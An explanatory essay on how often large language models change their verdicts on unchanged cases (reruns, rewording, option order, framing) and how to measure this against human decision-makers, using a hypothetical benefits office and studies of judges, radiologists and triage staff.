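# What Unstable AI Verdicts Imply for Delegating Frequent Decisions About Individuals

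## Unstable verdicts and why frequent decisions make them matter

A verdict is a person's or system's decision on one case, such as whether to grant a benefit, treat a patient as urgent, or interview an applicant. Verdict instability is a change in that decision when nothing relevant to the case has changed. Both people and large language models show this instability. Large language models are programs that read and write ordinary text, and offices, hospitals and employers can now use them to decide cases.

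In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) expect such models to be used most immediately to help or replace "street-level bureaucrats", the caseworkers who approve benefits and allocate scarce places in housing. Using real assessment data, they had several models compare homeless households in St. Louis and built priority lists from the comparisons. The same model produced different lists on different runs. Anyone considering delegating such decisions needs to know how many people would get a different answer on another run, and whether current officials are more consistent.

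### Four ways to get a different verdict

The simplest test of stability is to submit the same text twice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, call a model stable if it reaches the same conclusion every time. They took 500 US appeals cases on which the judges had split, condensed each into a question with two possible winners, and asked three leading models of the day each question 20 times. Each model changed its answer between runs on some of the questions. The rerun disagreement rate is the share of cases on which two identical runs give different verdicts.

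The effect of rewording is harder to test, because the wording has to change without changing the facts. A claimant who writes "I am unable to remain seated for longer than twenty minutes" should get the same verdict as one who writes "can't sit more than 20 min". In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told models to rewrite real consumer complaints in different styles without changing any facts. Two outside models then checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. Some of the apparent instability in such tests is therefore a proper response to altered facts, though Priest still found instability among the rewrites that neither checker flagged. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, but ten pairs are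 far too few to detect a problem that affects a few cases in a hundred.

Reordering keeps the words and changes their sequence. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports a test that asked each question twice, with the two answer options swapped. On one item, a model named Laya chose option A with probability 0.83 when A stood for "poor people" and 0.84 when A stood for "rich people", so its answer depended almost entirely on the option's position. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be a prompt that lists "grant" before "deny", or a file with the doctor's letter ahead of the employer's.

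The last of the four is a change in a personal attribute that should have no bearing on the case, such as a name. As with wording and order, the flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes when the tester changes only that feature. Attribute tests can reveal two different faults, because the verdicts may scatter in both directions or lean against one group. Each of Priest's complaints came in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different age, region, education and social class. An auditor who compared only group averages would have seen almost nothing wrong, because styles that suggested older, college-educated or better-off writers drew monetary remedies only slightly more often, with every gap within half a percentage point. But two styles of the same complaint got different monetary decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

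A verdict can change because the scenario was reworded or simply because the system was run again. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reran each scenario unchanged before altering it. Without that first step, the measured effect of wording would have included changes that rerunning alone produces. Scenarios on which the reruns agreed also tended to keep their verdict after the alterations. Much of the instability is therefore in borderline cases, where a system's verdicts are split across repeated runs.

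### Why a language model varies at all

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If a model reads a claim and puts 55% on "grant" and 45% on "deny", about 45 runs in 100 will end in a denial under ordinary sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can stray from the top-scoring token. At temperature zero the software always takes the top one, so every run should end in "grant".

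Runs at temperature zero can still differ, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to arithmetic. Computers store the model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 and then adding another 4 gives 1,230, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores for one person's claim can therefore depend on how busy the service was at the time.

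The differences are tiny and matter only where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model on each text twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The second solo run changed nothing. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were closest.

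A single changed token can change a model's verdict, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. Thinking Machines asked a large model for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When a model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, a small difference like this can lead to a different argument. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had picked opposite winners. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers gave the competing arguments different weight.

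Engineers can remove this kind of variation. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts by using software that fixes the order of addition, but the software slowed a speed test from 26 seconds to 42. An office that rents a model from a cloud provider may not have that option. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four models on one commercial platform with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Verdicts still changed between identical runs on 0.13% to about 10% of items, depending on the model. Ayyagari suspects the arithmetic but did not isolate the cause.

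Perfect repeatability would not solve the problem either. If "grant" and "deny" are nearly tied, it would stop chance variation on the server from changing the verdict on identical text, but a slightly different sentence in the claimant's letter could still change it.

### Bias and noise

Much of the present vocabulary for studying unstable judgment comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, while noise is unwanted scatter among judgments that should be the same. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates bias with a team at a shooting range whose shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, so that one could predict where its next shot will land.

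The two combine in a simple identity, which Kahneman set out for Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To see why, we can write each judgment's error, meaning its difference from the right answer, as *b* + *d*, where *b* is the average error and *d* is that error's departure from the average. The squared error is then *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². When we average this over all the judgments, the middle term vanishes because the departures cancel out. This leaves *b*², the square of the bias, plus the average of *d*², which is the square of the noise.

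Grant-or-deny verdicts fit the same formula if a grant counts as 1 and a denial as 0. Take one claim that the office ought to grant, and run it 100 times:

| Runs that grant it | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The system in the last row denies a valid claim every time, so its verdicts have no noise but twice the error of the coin flip in the second row. An office that looked only at stability would still prefer it.

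Agreement between different models is also weak reassurance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 of the most confident scoring mistakes of a model called Jev and gave the same items to several language models. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, while their general habits would predict about half.

*Noise* divides the scatter further, and *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, explains the parts using the example of criminal sentencing. Level noise comes from some judges being harsher overall than others. Pattern noise comes from judges responding differently to particular cases, such as one judge being unusually hard on a certain type of crime. Part of pattern noise is stable, since it reflects a judge's lasting leanings. The rest is occasion noise, which comes from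 passing circumstances such as the judge's mood or the weather.

An office that sends every claim to one fixed model has no level noise, because there is only one decider. For the same reason, it has no stable pattern noise in the sense of lasting differences between deciders. The model may well have leanings, such as a tendency to deny claims that rest on chronic pain, but that tendency applies to every claimant with chronic pain, so it counts as bias. A single model can still have occasion noise, which comes from reruns and from incidental differences in wording and order that should not affect the verdict. If the office splits its claims between two models, level and stable pattern noise come back.

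Algorithms do not remove noise as neatly as Sibony and Sunstein had hoped. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that a machine will keep producing the same judgments as long as its algorithm stays the same, and Sunstein (2022) wrote in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise. That is right for a fixed formula or a checklist. The law review piece objects that machine learning works differently from hand-written rules, because a model trained on noisy, biased human decisions may reproduce them consistently, which replaces noise with bias. Language models add a more basic problem, since many of them, as offices actually use them, do not consistently give the same verdict on the same case.

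### The benefits office

Suppose an office uses a language model to decide 10,000 disability-benefit claims a month. For 92% of the claims, the model gives the same verdict on every run. For the other 8%, or 800 claims, each run is equally likely to grant or deny the claim. Real systems also have cases at every point in between, such as claims granted on nine runs in ten, but this example omits them to keep the arithmetic simple.

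If the model decided the whole month's claims twice, the 9,200 fixed claims would come out the same both times. Each coin-flip claim has a one in two chance of coming out differently, so about 400 of them would. The rerun disagreement rate is therefore 4%, and about 400 claimants a month, or 4,800 a year, would have got the other verdict from a second run. The 4% is not an error rate, because the model may also be deciding any number of the fixed claims wrongly every time.

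If 4% of verdicts were unstable, a caseworker with 25 claims a month would have one affected claimant a month, but a model that took over every caseworker's claims would affect many more. Most claimants face no such risk, while someone whose condition is close to the eligibility threshold and who has to reapply every year may have the outcome decided by chance each time.

Hardly anyone would notice this instability, because the monthly totals look steady. About 400 of the 800 coin-flip claims are granted each month, and chance alone will rarely move that number by more than 30. Ayyagari found the same pattern with the study's main model, which judged competing AI systems. Individual verdicts changed between runs, but the set of top-ranked systems stayed the same in all ten.

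The claimant can't easily see this instability either. Kahneman told Nesterak that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a candidate because she is a woman, whereas noise shows only in the statistics of many judgments. A refused claimant gets one letter, from one run. Its reasons may be sensible, but a letter granting the claim could have been just as sensible. Appeals are a poor remedy. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied US disability benefits and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. A claimant who doesn't know that luck played a part also has less reason to appeal.

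Courts treat deciding a case by chance as a serious matter. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child-custody matter by tossing a coin, and whom the state's Supreme Court removed from the bench. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects randomness in machine learning with the law's concern about arbitrary decisions and due process. Shull knew he had tossed a coin, but in the benefits office nobody knows which 800 claims were decided by chance, and nobody can find out without running the claims again.

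## Measuring how often an AI system changes its verdict

Before its system goes live, the benefits office should use a sample of past claims to measure how often the system changes its verdict. The office should follow the steps in order, because each one provides the comparison for the next.

### The procedure

The office first fixes the exact model version, the temperature, the prompt and the software around the model. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and an update between two runs would look like instability. The surrounding software can matter just as much. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries from one to five. It repeated its rating on 99.8% of identical requests when they called it directly, but on only 68.4% when they sent the items in batches of fifty through an agent harness, which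 is software that lets a model carry out longer jobs. So the office should test the whole system that will decide claims, not the bare model.

Next, the office reruns each sampled claim several times with identical text, which gives the rerun disagreement rate. The sample has to be large. If the true rate is 4%, running 1,000 claims twice will usually give a figure between about 3% and 5%, while running 100 claims twice could easily give anything from 0% to 8%.

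The office changes irrelevant features only after that, and one at a time. If staff reworded the claimant's letter and also moved the doctor's report to the front, they couldn't tell which edit had changed the verdict. People then have to read the altered claims to confirm that the facts are still the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had two reviewers read 100 altered stories. Both found the central conflict intact in every story, and 94% of the stories passed all the checks, which also covered tone and coherence.

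The last step is to compare the flip rate with the rerun disagreement rate. This requires rerunning the altered claims too, because their verdicts may vary more or less between runs than the verdicts on the original claims.

### What the rates mean

Suppose the system grants a certain claim with probability *p* on each run. Two runs disagree if the first grants and the second denies, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or if the first denies and the second grants, which has the same probability. So:

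pairwise disagreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The office estimates this from real runs by counting the pairs of runs that disagree. If seven of ten runs grant a claim, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 47%. The average of this percentage over all claims is the rerun disagreement rate.

When there are more than two possible verdicts, researchers often use normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

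Here *K* is the number of possible verdicts and *p*ₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*. The result is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all the possible verdicts. The scale depends on *K*, so an even split between "grant" and "deny" scores 1 if those are the only options, but 0.43 if there are five.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a third measure, outcome consistency, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run an AI agent on the same task five times, take *p* as the share of successes, and compute (2*p* − 1)². This equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 minus twice the pairwise disagreement. The scale is harsh, since an agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36.

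| Share of runs that grant | Pairwise disagreement | Normalized entropy | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 98% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the system grants the original claim with probability *p* and the reworded claim with probability *q*. One run of each will disagree, which counts as a flip, with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same version will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*), averaged over the two versions. The flip rate therefore exceeds the average rerun disagreement rate by (*p* − *q*)².

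Squaring makes moderate effects look small. A rewording that cuts a claimant's chance of a grant from 60% to 40% adds only four percentage points to the flip rate, though the claimant has lost a third of their chance. For borderline claims, the office should therefore use repeated runs to estimate *p* and *q* as well as the difference in flip rates.

### The same 4% in two different offices

In the office described earlier, the 4% came from the 8% of claims that were equally likely to get either verdict. If every claim in a second office had a 2% chance of getting its less likely verdict, the rate there would also be about 4% (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). Average outcome consistency would be 0.92 in both offices.

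The second office can fix most of its problem by running each claim three times and taking the majority verdict. About 200 of its 10,000 claimants would get the minority verdict from a single run, but only about 12 would from the vote of three. The first office would gain nothing, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss. It has to find the 800 claims and have people decide them, or write a clearer rule for whatever makes them close. The second office has no such group to find. If it sent a caseworker every claim whose verdicts split over five runs, it would send about 960 a month, nearly all of which had split by chance.

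We can distinguish these two offices by running the system ten times on each claim, but not by running it only twice. In the first office, 92% of claims would get the same verdict in all ten runs, and most of the others would split between 3–7 and 7–3. In the second, about 17% of claims would have one run that disagreed with the other nine, and hardly any would have three dissenting runs.

### What reruns alone change

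Much of the evidence on reruns comes from the common practice of using models to grade other models' answers, known as LLM-as-a-judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, compare two fixed answers to each of 500 questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judge could choose either answer or a tie. Yorke kept the model version fixed, set the temperature to zero and did all the main runs on one day. Three identical runs gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but pairs of runs disagreed about the outcome on an average of 21.2% of questions. Between the first two runs, the verdict moved towards one answer on 56 questions and towards the other on 49, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

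These changes clustered the way the first office's do. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when a separate run had rated the two answers equal, and around 5% of the time when that run had shown a strong preference.

On this evidence alone, I would not expect a grant-or-deny system to change 21.2% of its decisions on a rerun, because many of the changes in Yorke's results were moves into or out of a tie. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed, depending on the setup, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. This fits the idea that one early difference in a written argument can grow into a different conclusion, though under the original judging criteria the label-only setup also dropped some other instructions. That setup called far more ties, 43.5% against 18.5%, so it was steadier partly because it more often declined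 to pick a winner.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in agents as well. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on general research tasks and on simulated customer service, where the agent issues refunds and cancels bookings. Even the newest models often completed a task on one run and failed it on another. The customer-service tasks more closely resemble the work of a benefits office, but there were only 26 of them, because the researchers kept only those that earlier work had checked for errors.

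Their measure of robustness to rewording would be a poor choice for the office. It divides the success rate on paraphrased tasks by the success rate on the originals. If paraphrasing made ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right, the system would get a perfect score even though the decisions for 20 people had changed.

### What rewording adds

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the broadest of these tests. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each gave every post one of five verdicts, such as "the writer is at fault" or "no one is at fault". Another model then altered the posts in eleven ways, and the four models gave about 129,000 verdicts on the altered versions. On a smaller set of posts, the researchers changed only how they asked for the verdict.

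| Change | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Moving the same instructions to the system message | 22.5% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |

(The system message is the part of the input where an operator puts standing instructions.)

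For comparison, verdicts differed across three identical runs on 8.3% of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more than rerunning did. This is roughly right for the four models together but not for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts differed across identical runs on 3.9% of posts and changed 7.3% of the time after surface edits. The 8.3% figure also overstates how often any two runs disagree. When one run in three differs, only two of the three pairs disagree, so the pairwise rate is about 5.5%. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect beyond rerun noise.

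The effect of point of view is well above the noise. Third-person retellings changed 27.3% of verdicts, and neutral first-person retellings changed 21.3%. The retellings also dropped the forum's jargon, which may explain part of the effect. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be comparing a claim in the claimant's own words with the same claim written up by an adviser.

Changes to the instructions pose a different problem, because the office chooses one prompt and uses it for every claimant. Across 1,200 posts, the three structured ways of asking agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts. If benefits decisions varied as much, where a programmer put the instructions would determine the outcome of many claims, and rerunning the finished system would not reveal this.

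Reruns help predict which cases are fragile. On 200 posts, the researchers computed normalized entropy from 14 runs and used a fifteenth as the reference verdict, so that one odd run couldn't inflate both the entropy and the measured flips. The correlation between entropy and later flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 0.37 to 0.71.) Going from an entropy of 0.05 to 0.4 roughly doubled the predicted chance of a flip. Entropy is therefore useful for finding suspect cases, but it predicts flips too weakly to establish that the other cases are stable.

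JudgeSense measures how much the wording of an instruction alone changes a model's verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each of its 880 items to 25 models, none of them from OpenAI, under two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They ran each version twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical runs. After this correction, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when models rated coherence, 5.7 when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the better response and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage.

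Most of the excess for coherence came from its five-point scale. When the researchers collapsed the ratings to high or low, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. An office that asks a model to score the severity of a disability from one to five should therefore expect more changes in the answers than one that asks a yes-or-no question, although most changes in JudgeSense were by one point on the scale.

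Subtracting the effect of noise can make a noisy model look insensitive to wording. On coherence, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating under both wordings for 66.8% of items, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did for 61.6%. When the text was identical, Llama always gave the same rating, but DeepSeek did so only 67.0% of the time. The measured effect of rewording was therefore 33.2 points for Llama and 5.4 for DeepSeek, although someone using DeepSeek would have seen more ratings change. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret the difference when a model's agreement with itself is below 90%. The office should look at both agreement rates before subtracting one from the other.

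### Same facts, different emphasis

Besides choosing different words, real claimants stress one side of their situation. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this emphasis with FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 scenarios drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between people's roles. The main tests used the small open models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

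Retelling a scenario to emphasize a particular value, such as care for others, changed 36% to 47% of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. Describing one option by its short-term effects and the other by its long-term effects changed 23% to 38%, compared with 16% to 23% for paraphrases. Vivid language changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and closed models. The conference version of the work, *FRAGILE*, adds that the decisions consistently changed in the direction the framing favoured. In a benefits office, this would bias decisions towards people who know how to present a claim.

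Probabilities allow a cleaner test because they can be reworded without changing the facts. A "60% chance of success" is also a "40% chance of not succeeding". In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven models to answer yes, no or uncertain. Switching between the two phrasings changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

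But only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the hopeful phrasing to "no" under the gloomy one. Whether 32.4% or 0.63% matters more depends on what the office does with "uncertain" verdicts. If it sends those claims to a caseworker, a doctor's choice of phrase may determine whether a person reviews the file.

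Zhang and colleagues also repeated identical requests as a control. Using three of the models and more conversational prompts, they found that verdicts differed 7.1% of the time between identical requests and 34.3% of the time between requests phrased as gains and as losses. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the gain-loss difference fell to 6.7%, about the same as for identical requests.

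### Whether newer and reasoning models are steadier

Newer models are not always more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of releases, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Among the 16 models that Bellibatlu and colleagues could compare on every task, the newest Gemini was the most stable, but Llama 4 Scout, also a recent model, was the least stable. In the gain-loss study, GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

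The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Rabanser and colleagues found them more reliable in general. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions for four of these models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, 19.4% of verdicts flipped. That is slightly lower than the 22% to 28% for ordinary models between pairs of structured instructions, though the two figures cover different sets of posts. When the reasoning showed the model checking its own conclusion under all three sets of instructions, the verdicts matched only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it showed no checking under any of them. I doubt that the checking caused the instability, because difficult posts probably lead to both.

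*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* has a better design for this question because it tests the same models with reasoning on and off. Across 100 moral scenarios, changing this setting changed 1% of majority verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Reasoning did not make any of the five models more consistent on the ten paraphrased pairs.

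The same experiment produced some of the best results for stability. Over three identical runs, each model's yes-or-no verdict changed on zero to seven of the 100 scenarios. In JudgeSense, about a third of the model-task combinations had rerun agreement of at least 99%. An office with a suitable model and a clear question might match these results.

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas. They worded the proposed action in each dilemma four ways, as something people "should" or "should not" do and in two conditional forms, and asked each model 30 times whether it agreed. For each dilemma, they measured the gap between the wordings with the highest and lowest share of runs endorsing the action. The gap averaged 52 percentage points, but for Gemini 3 Flash it was zero on every dilemma. The same model changed 23.4% of its answers in the gain-loss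 study. Stability in one test is weak evidence of stability in another, so the office has to measure its own model on its own claims.

On the two dilemmas about war, one involving collateral damage and the other interrogation, the gap was 50 points for GPT-5.2 and 88 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's average gap across all subjects from 48 points to 23 but raised its gap on war from zero to 57, so an average improvement can hide a large deterioration in one kind of case. Two short written dilemmas are poor evidence of how a model would behave in a military simulation, where each decision changes the next situation.

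### Mistakes that spoil the measurement

The most common mistake is to skip the reruns and attribute every change to the wording. When Yorke added a sentence telling the judge that the task was coding assistance, 23.3% of outcomes differed from the default setup. Unchanged reruns of the two setups differed by almost as much, so 3.8 percentage points could be attributed to the sentence. The reruns also have to use the setup being tested. Rerun disagreement in Yorke's experiment ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the instructions, so a rate from another setup could hide a real effect or suggest one that doesn't exist.

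Testing only one kind of rewording can also miss unstable verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same under surface edits but changed when the point of view changed. An office that tested only surface edits would have counted all of these verdicts as stable. Keeping the answer options in a fixed order can also make a model look more stable than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense in which the correct option always came first, so a model that answered "A" every time looked perfectly consistent.

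That earlier version also had the opposite fault. One of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, so a model whose verdict stayed the same appeared to have changed it. Other shifts in meaning are harder to catch. One of FRAGILE's examples changes "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which removes the statement that the ideology is harmful. Elkins and Chun treat disagreement with "they should not do it" as support for doing it, but someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can reasonably disagree with both "should" and "should not".

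The benefits office could easily make the same error. If a test rewrites "I can't sit for more than twenty minutes" as "I find it hard to sit for long", it removes a number that the eligibility rule may depend on, so a change in the system's verdict might be correct.

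## Measuring how consistent the human decision-makers are

The benefits office now knows that its model changes a verdict 4% of the time, but not whether the people who decide claims today are more or less consistent. To find out, it needs a human baseline, which is a measurement of how inconsistent those people are. Few agencies have this figure, because each case normally goes to one person and nobody decides it again.

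### How a noise audit works

In a noise audit, several people judge the same cases from identical files, without talking to each other. The auditor can measure how much they disagree without knowing the right answers. For grant-or-deny decisions, the auditor counts the pairs of people who disagree on each case, just as one would count pairs of repeated model runs that disagree.

When judgments are amounts of money, auditors can measure how far apart two of them are by dividing the difference by the average. If one insurance underwriter quotes a premium of $8,000 and another quotes $14,000 for the same customer, the difference is $6,000 and the average is $11,000, so they differ by 55%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise* that this was the median difference between pairs of underwriters at a large insurance company. The company's claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims,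 differed by 43%. Executives had typically expected a difference of about 10%.

The best-known audits are of criminal sentencing. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges identical reports on 20 defendants and asked what sentence they would impose. In an extortion case, the sentences ran from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. William Austin and Thomas Williams found similar disagreement over minor crimes in *A Survey of Judges' Responses to Simulated Legal Cases* (1977). They gave five cases to 47 judges, whose sentences for one burglary ranged from 30 days and a $100 fine to five years.

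Ranges like these depend on the two most extreme judges and grow as more judges take part. A standard deviation is more useful because it describes the typical scatter and can be divided into parts. *Noise* divides it for a 1981 survey in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the standard deviation among judges on the same case was 3.4 years. Level noise (some judges being harsher overall) and pattern noise (judges reacting differently to particular cases) each came to 2.4 years. Their squares add up to the square of the total (2.4² + 2.4² is roughly 3.4²).

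The survey could not break the scatter down any further. A judge who gave one defendant an unusually long sentence might give the same sentence every time they saw that case, or might have been in a bad mood that day. An auditor can distinguish these possibilities only by giving the decision-maker the same case again after they have forgotten it.

### Clinicians and fingerprint examiners

Medicine has more of these repeat tests than law does. In *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography (CT) Interpretation*, Abujudeh and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists each reread 60 scans, 30 of their own and 30 first read by colleagues. The new reading differed in some major way from a colleague's earlier reading in 26% of cases and from the radiologist's own in 32%. With only three radiologists, the gap between 26% and 32% means little, but they agreed with themselves no better than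 with each other. This suggests that most of the disagreement was occasion noise, which is variation caused by passing circumstances.

Lasting differences between readers can also be large. In *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (Elmore and colleagues, 1994), ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. Among women without cancer, one radiologist recommended an immediate further work-up for 11% and another for 65%.

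Emergency triage is closer to the decisions an office might give to a language model, because staff sort people into a few categories from a short description. In *Inconsistency of Emergency Department Triage* (1998), Wuerz and colleagues had 87 emergency staff rate the urgency of five written cases twice, about six weeks apart. Only about a quarter gave all five cases the same rating both times. If every case was equally likely to change, about one rating in four changed.

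Agreement between different members of staff was also poor, with a kappa of about 0.35. Kappa compares observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that two people would reach if their ratings were unrelated:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Policing has little comparable data on officers' decisions in the field, but there is a good study of fingerprint examiners. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated their conclusions on 90.0% of pairs from the same finger and 85.9% of pairs from different fingers. Most changes were to "inconclusive", much as the language models moved between "no" and "uncertain" when a probability was rephrased.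 The examiners were less consistent on comparisons they considered difficult, so a baseline measured on easy cases would overstate their consistency.

### The asylum dispute

Researchers have tried to measure inconsistency among asylum judges without an audit, using the records of ordinary cases. The best-known attempt is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), in which Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied almost 80,000 US immigration court decisions from 2000 to 2004. Among the 23 Miami judges who had each decided at least 50 claims by Colombians, grant rates ran from 5% to 88%. In Los Angeles, the rates for Chinese applicants ran from 9% to 81%. Because courts assigned cases to judges at random, Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues concluded that the most important moment in a case was often "the instant in which a clerk randomly assigns an application".

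The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in 2016, when it estimated that a representative applicant's chance of being granted asylum could differ by 47 to 57 percentage points between two judges with similar backgrounds.

In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) challenged both studies, arguing that a grant rate describes one judge's decisions overall, while agreement depends on what two judges would do with the same case. Two judges who each grant half their cases could agree on every case or on none, depending on whether they would grant the same half or opposite halves.

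We can work out how much the grant rates do reveal. Suppose two judges would grant shares *a* and *b* of the same set of cases, and that both would grant a share *m*. Then:

agreement = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*m*

The overlap *m* is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least the larger of zero and *a* + *b* − 1. For two judges who each grant 50%, agreement can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. For the two most extreme judges in Miami, who granted 5% and 88%, it must be between 7% and 17%. If those two judges heard comparable cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them.

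Judges with similar grant rates may still disagree about individual cases, but very different rates do prove disagreement if the judges' cases are comparable. Auerbach and Sobel give several reasons to doubt that the asylum cases were comparable. Some judges are more likely to receive certain kinds of case, such as those involving children. Two judges who served in different years could never have received the same case. People already facing removal can also decide whether to apply for asylum after they learn who their judge is, so a lenient judge may attract weaker applications. The gap between the most and least generous judges is also a poor guide to how much a typical pair differs.

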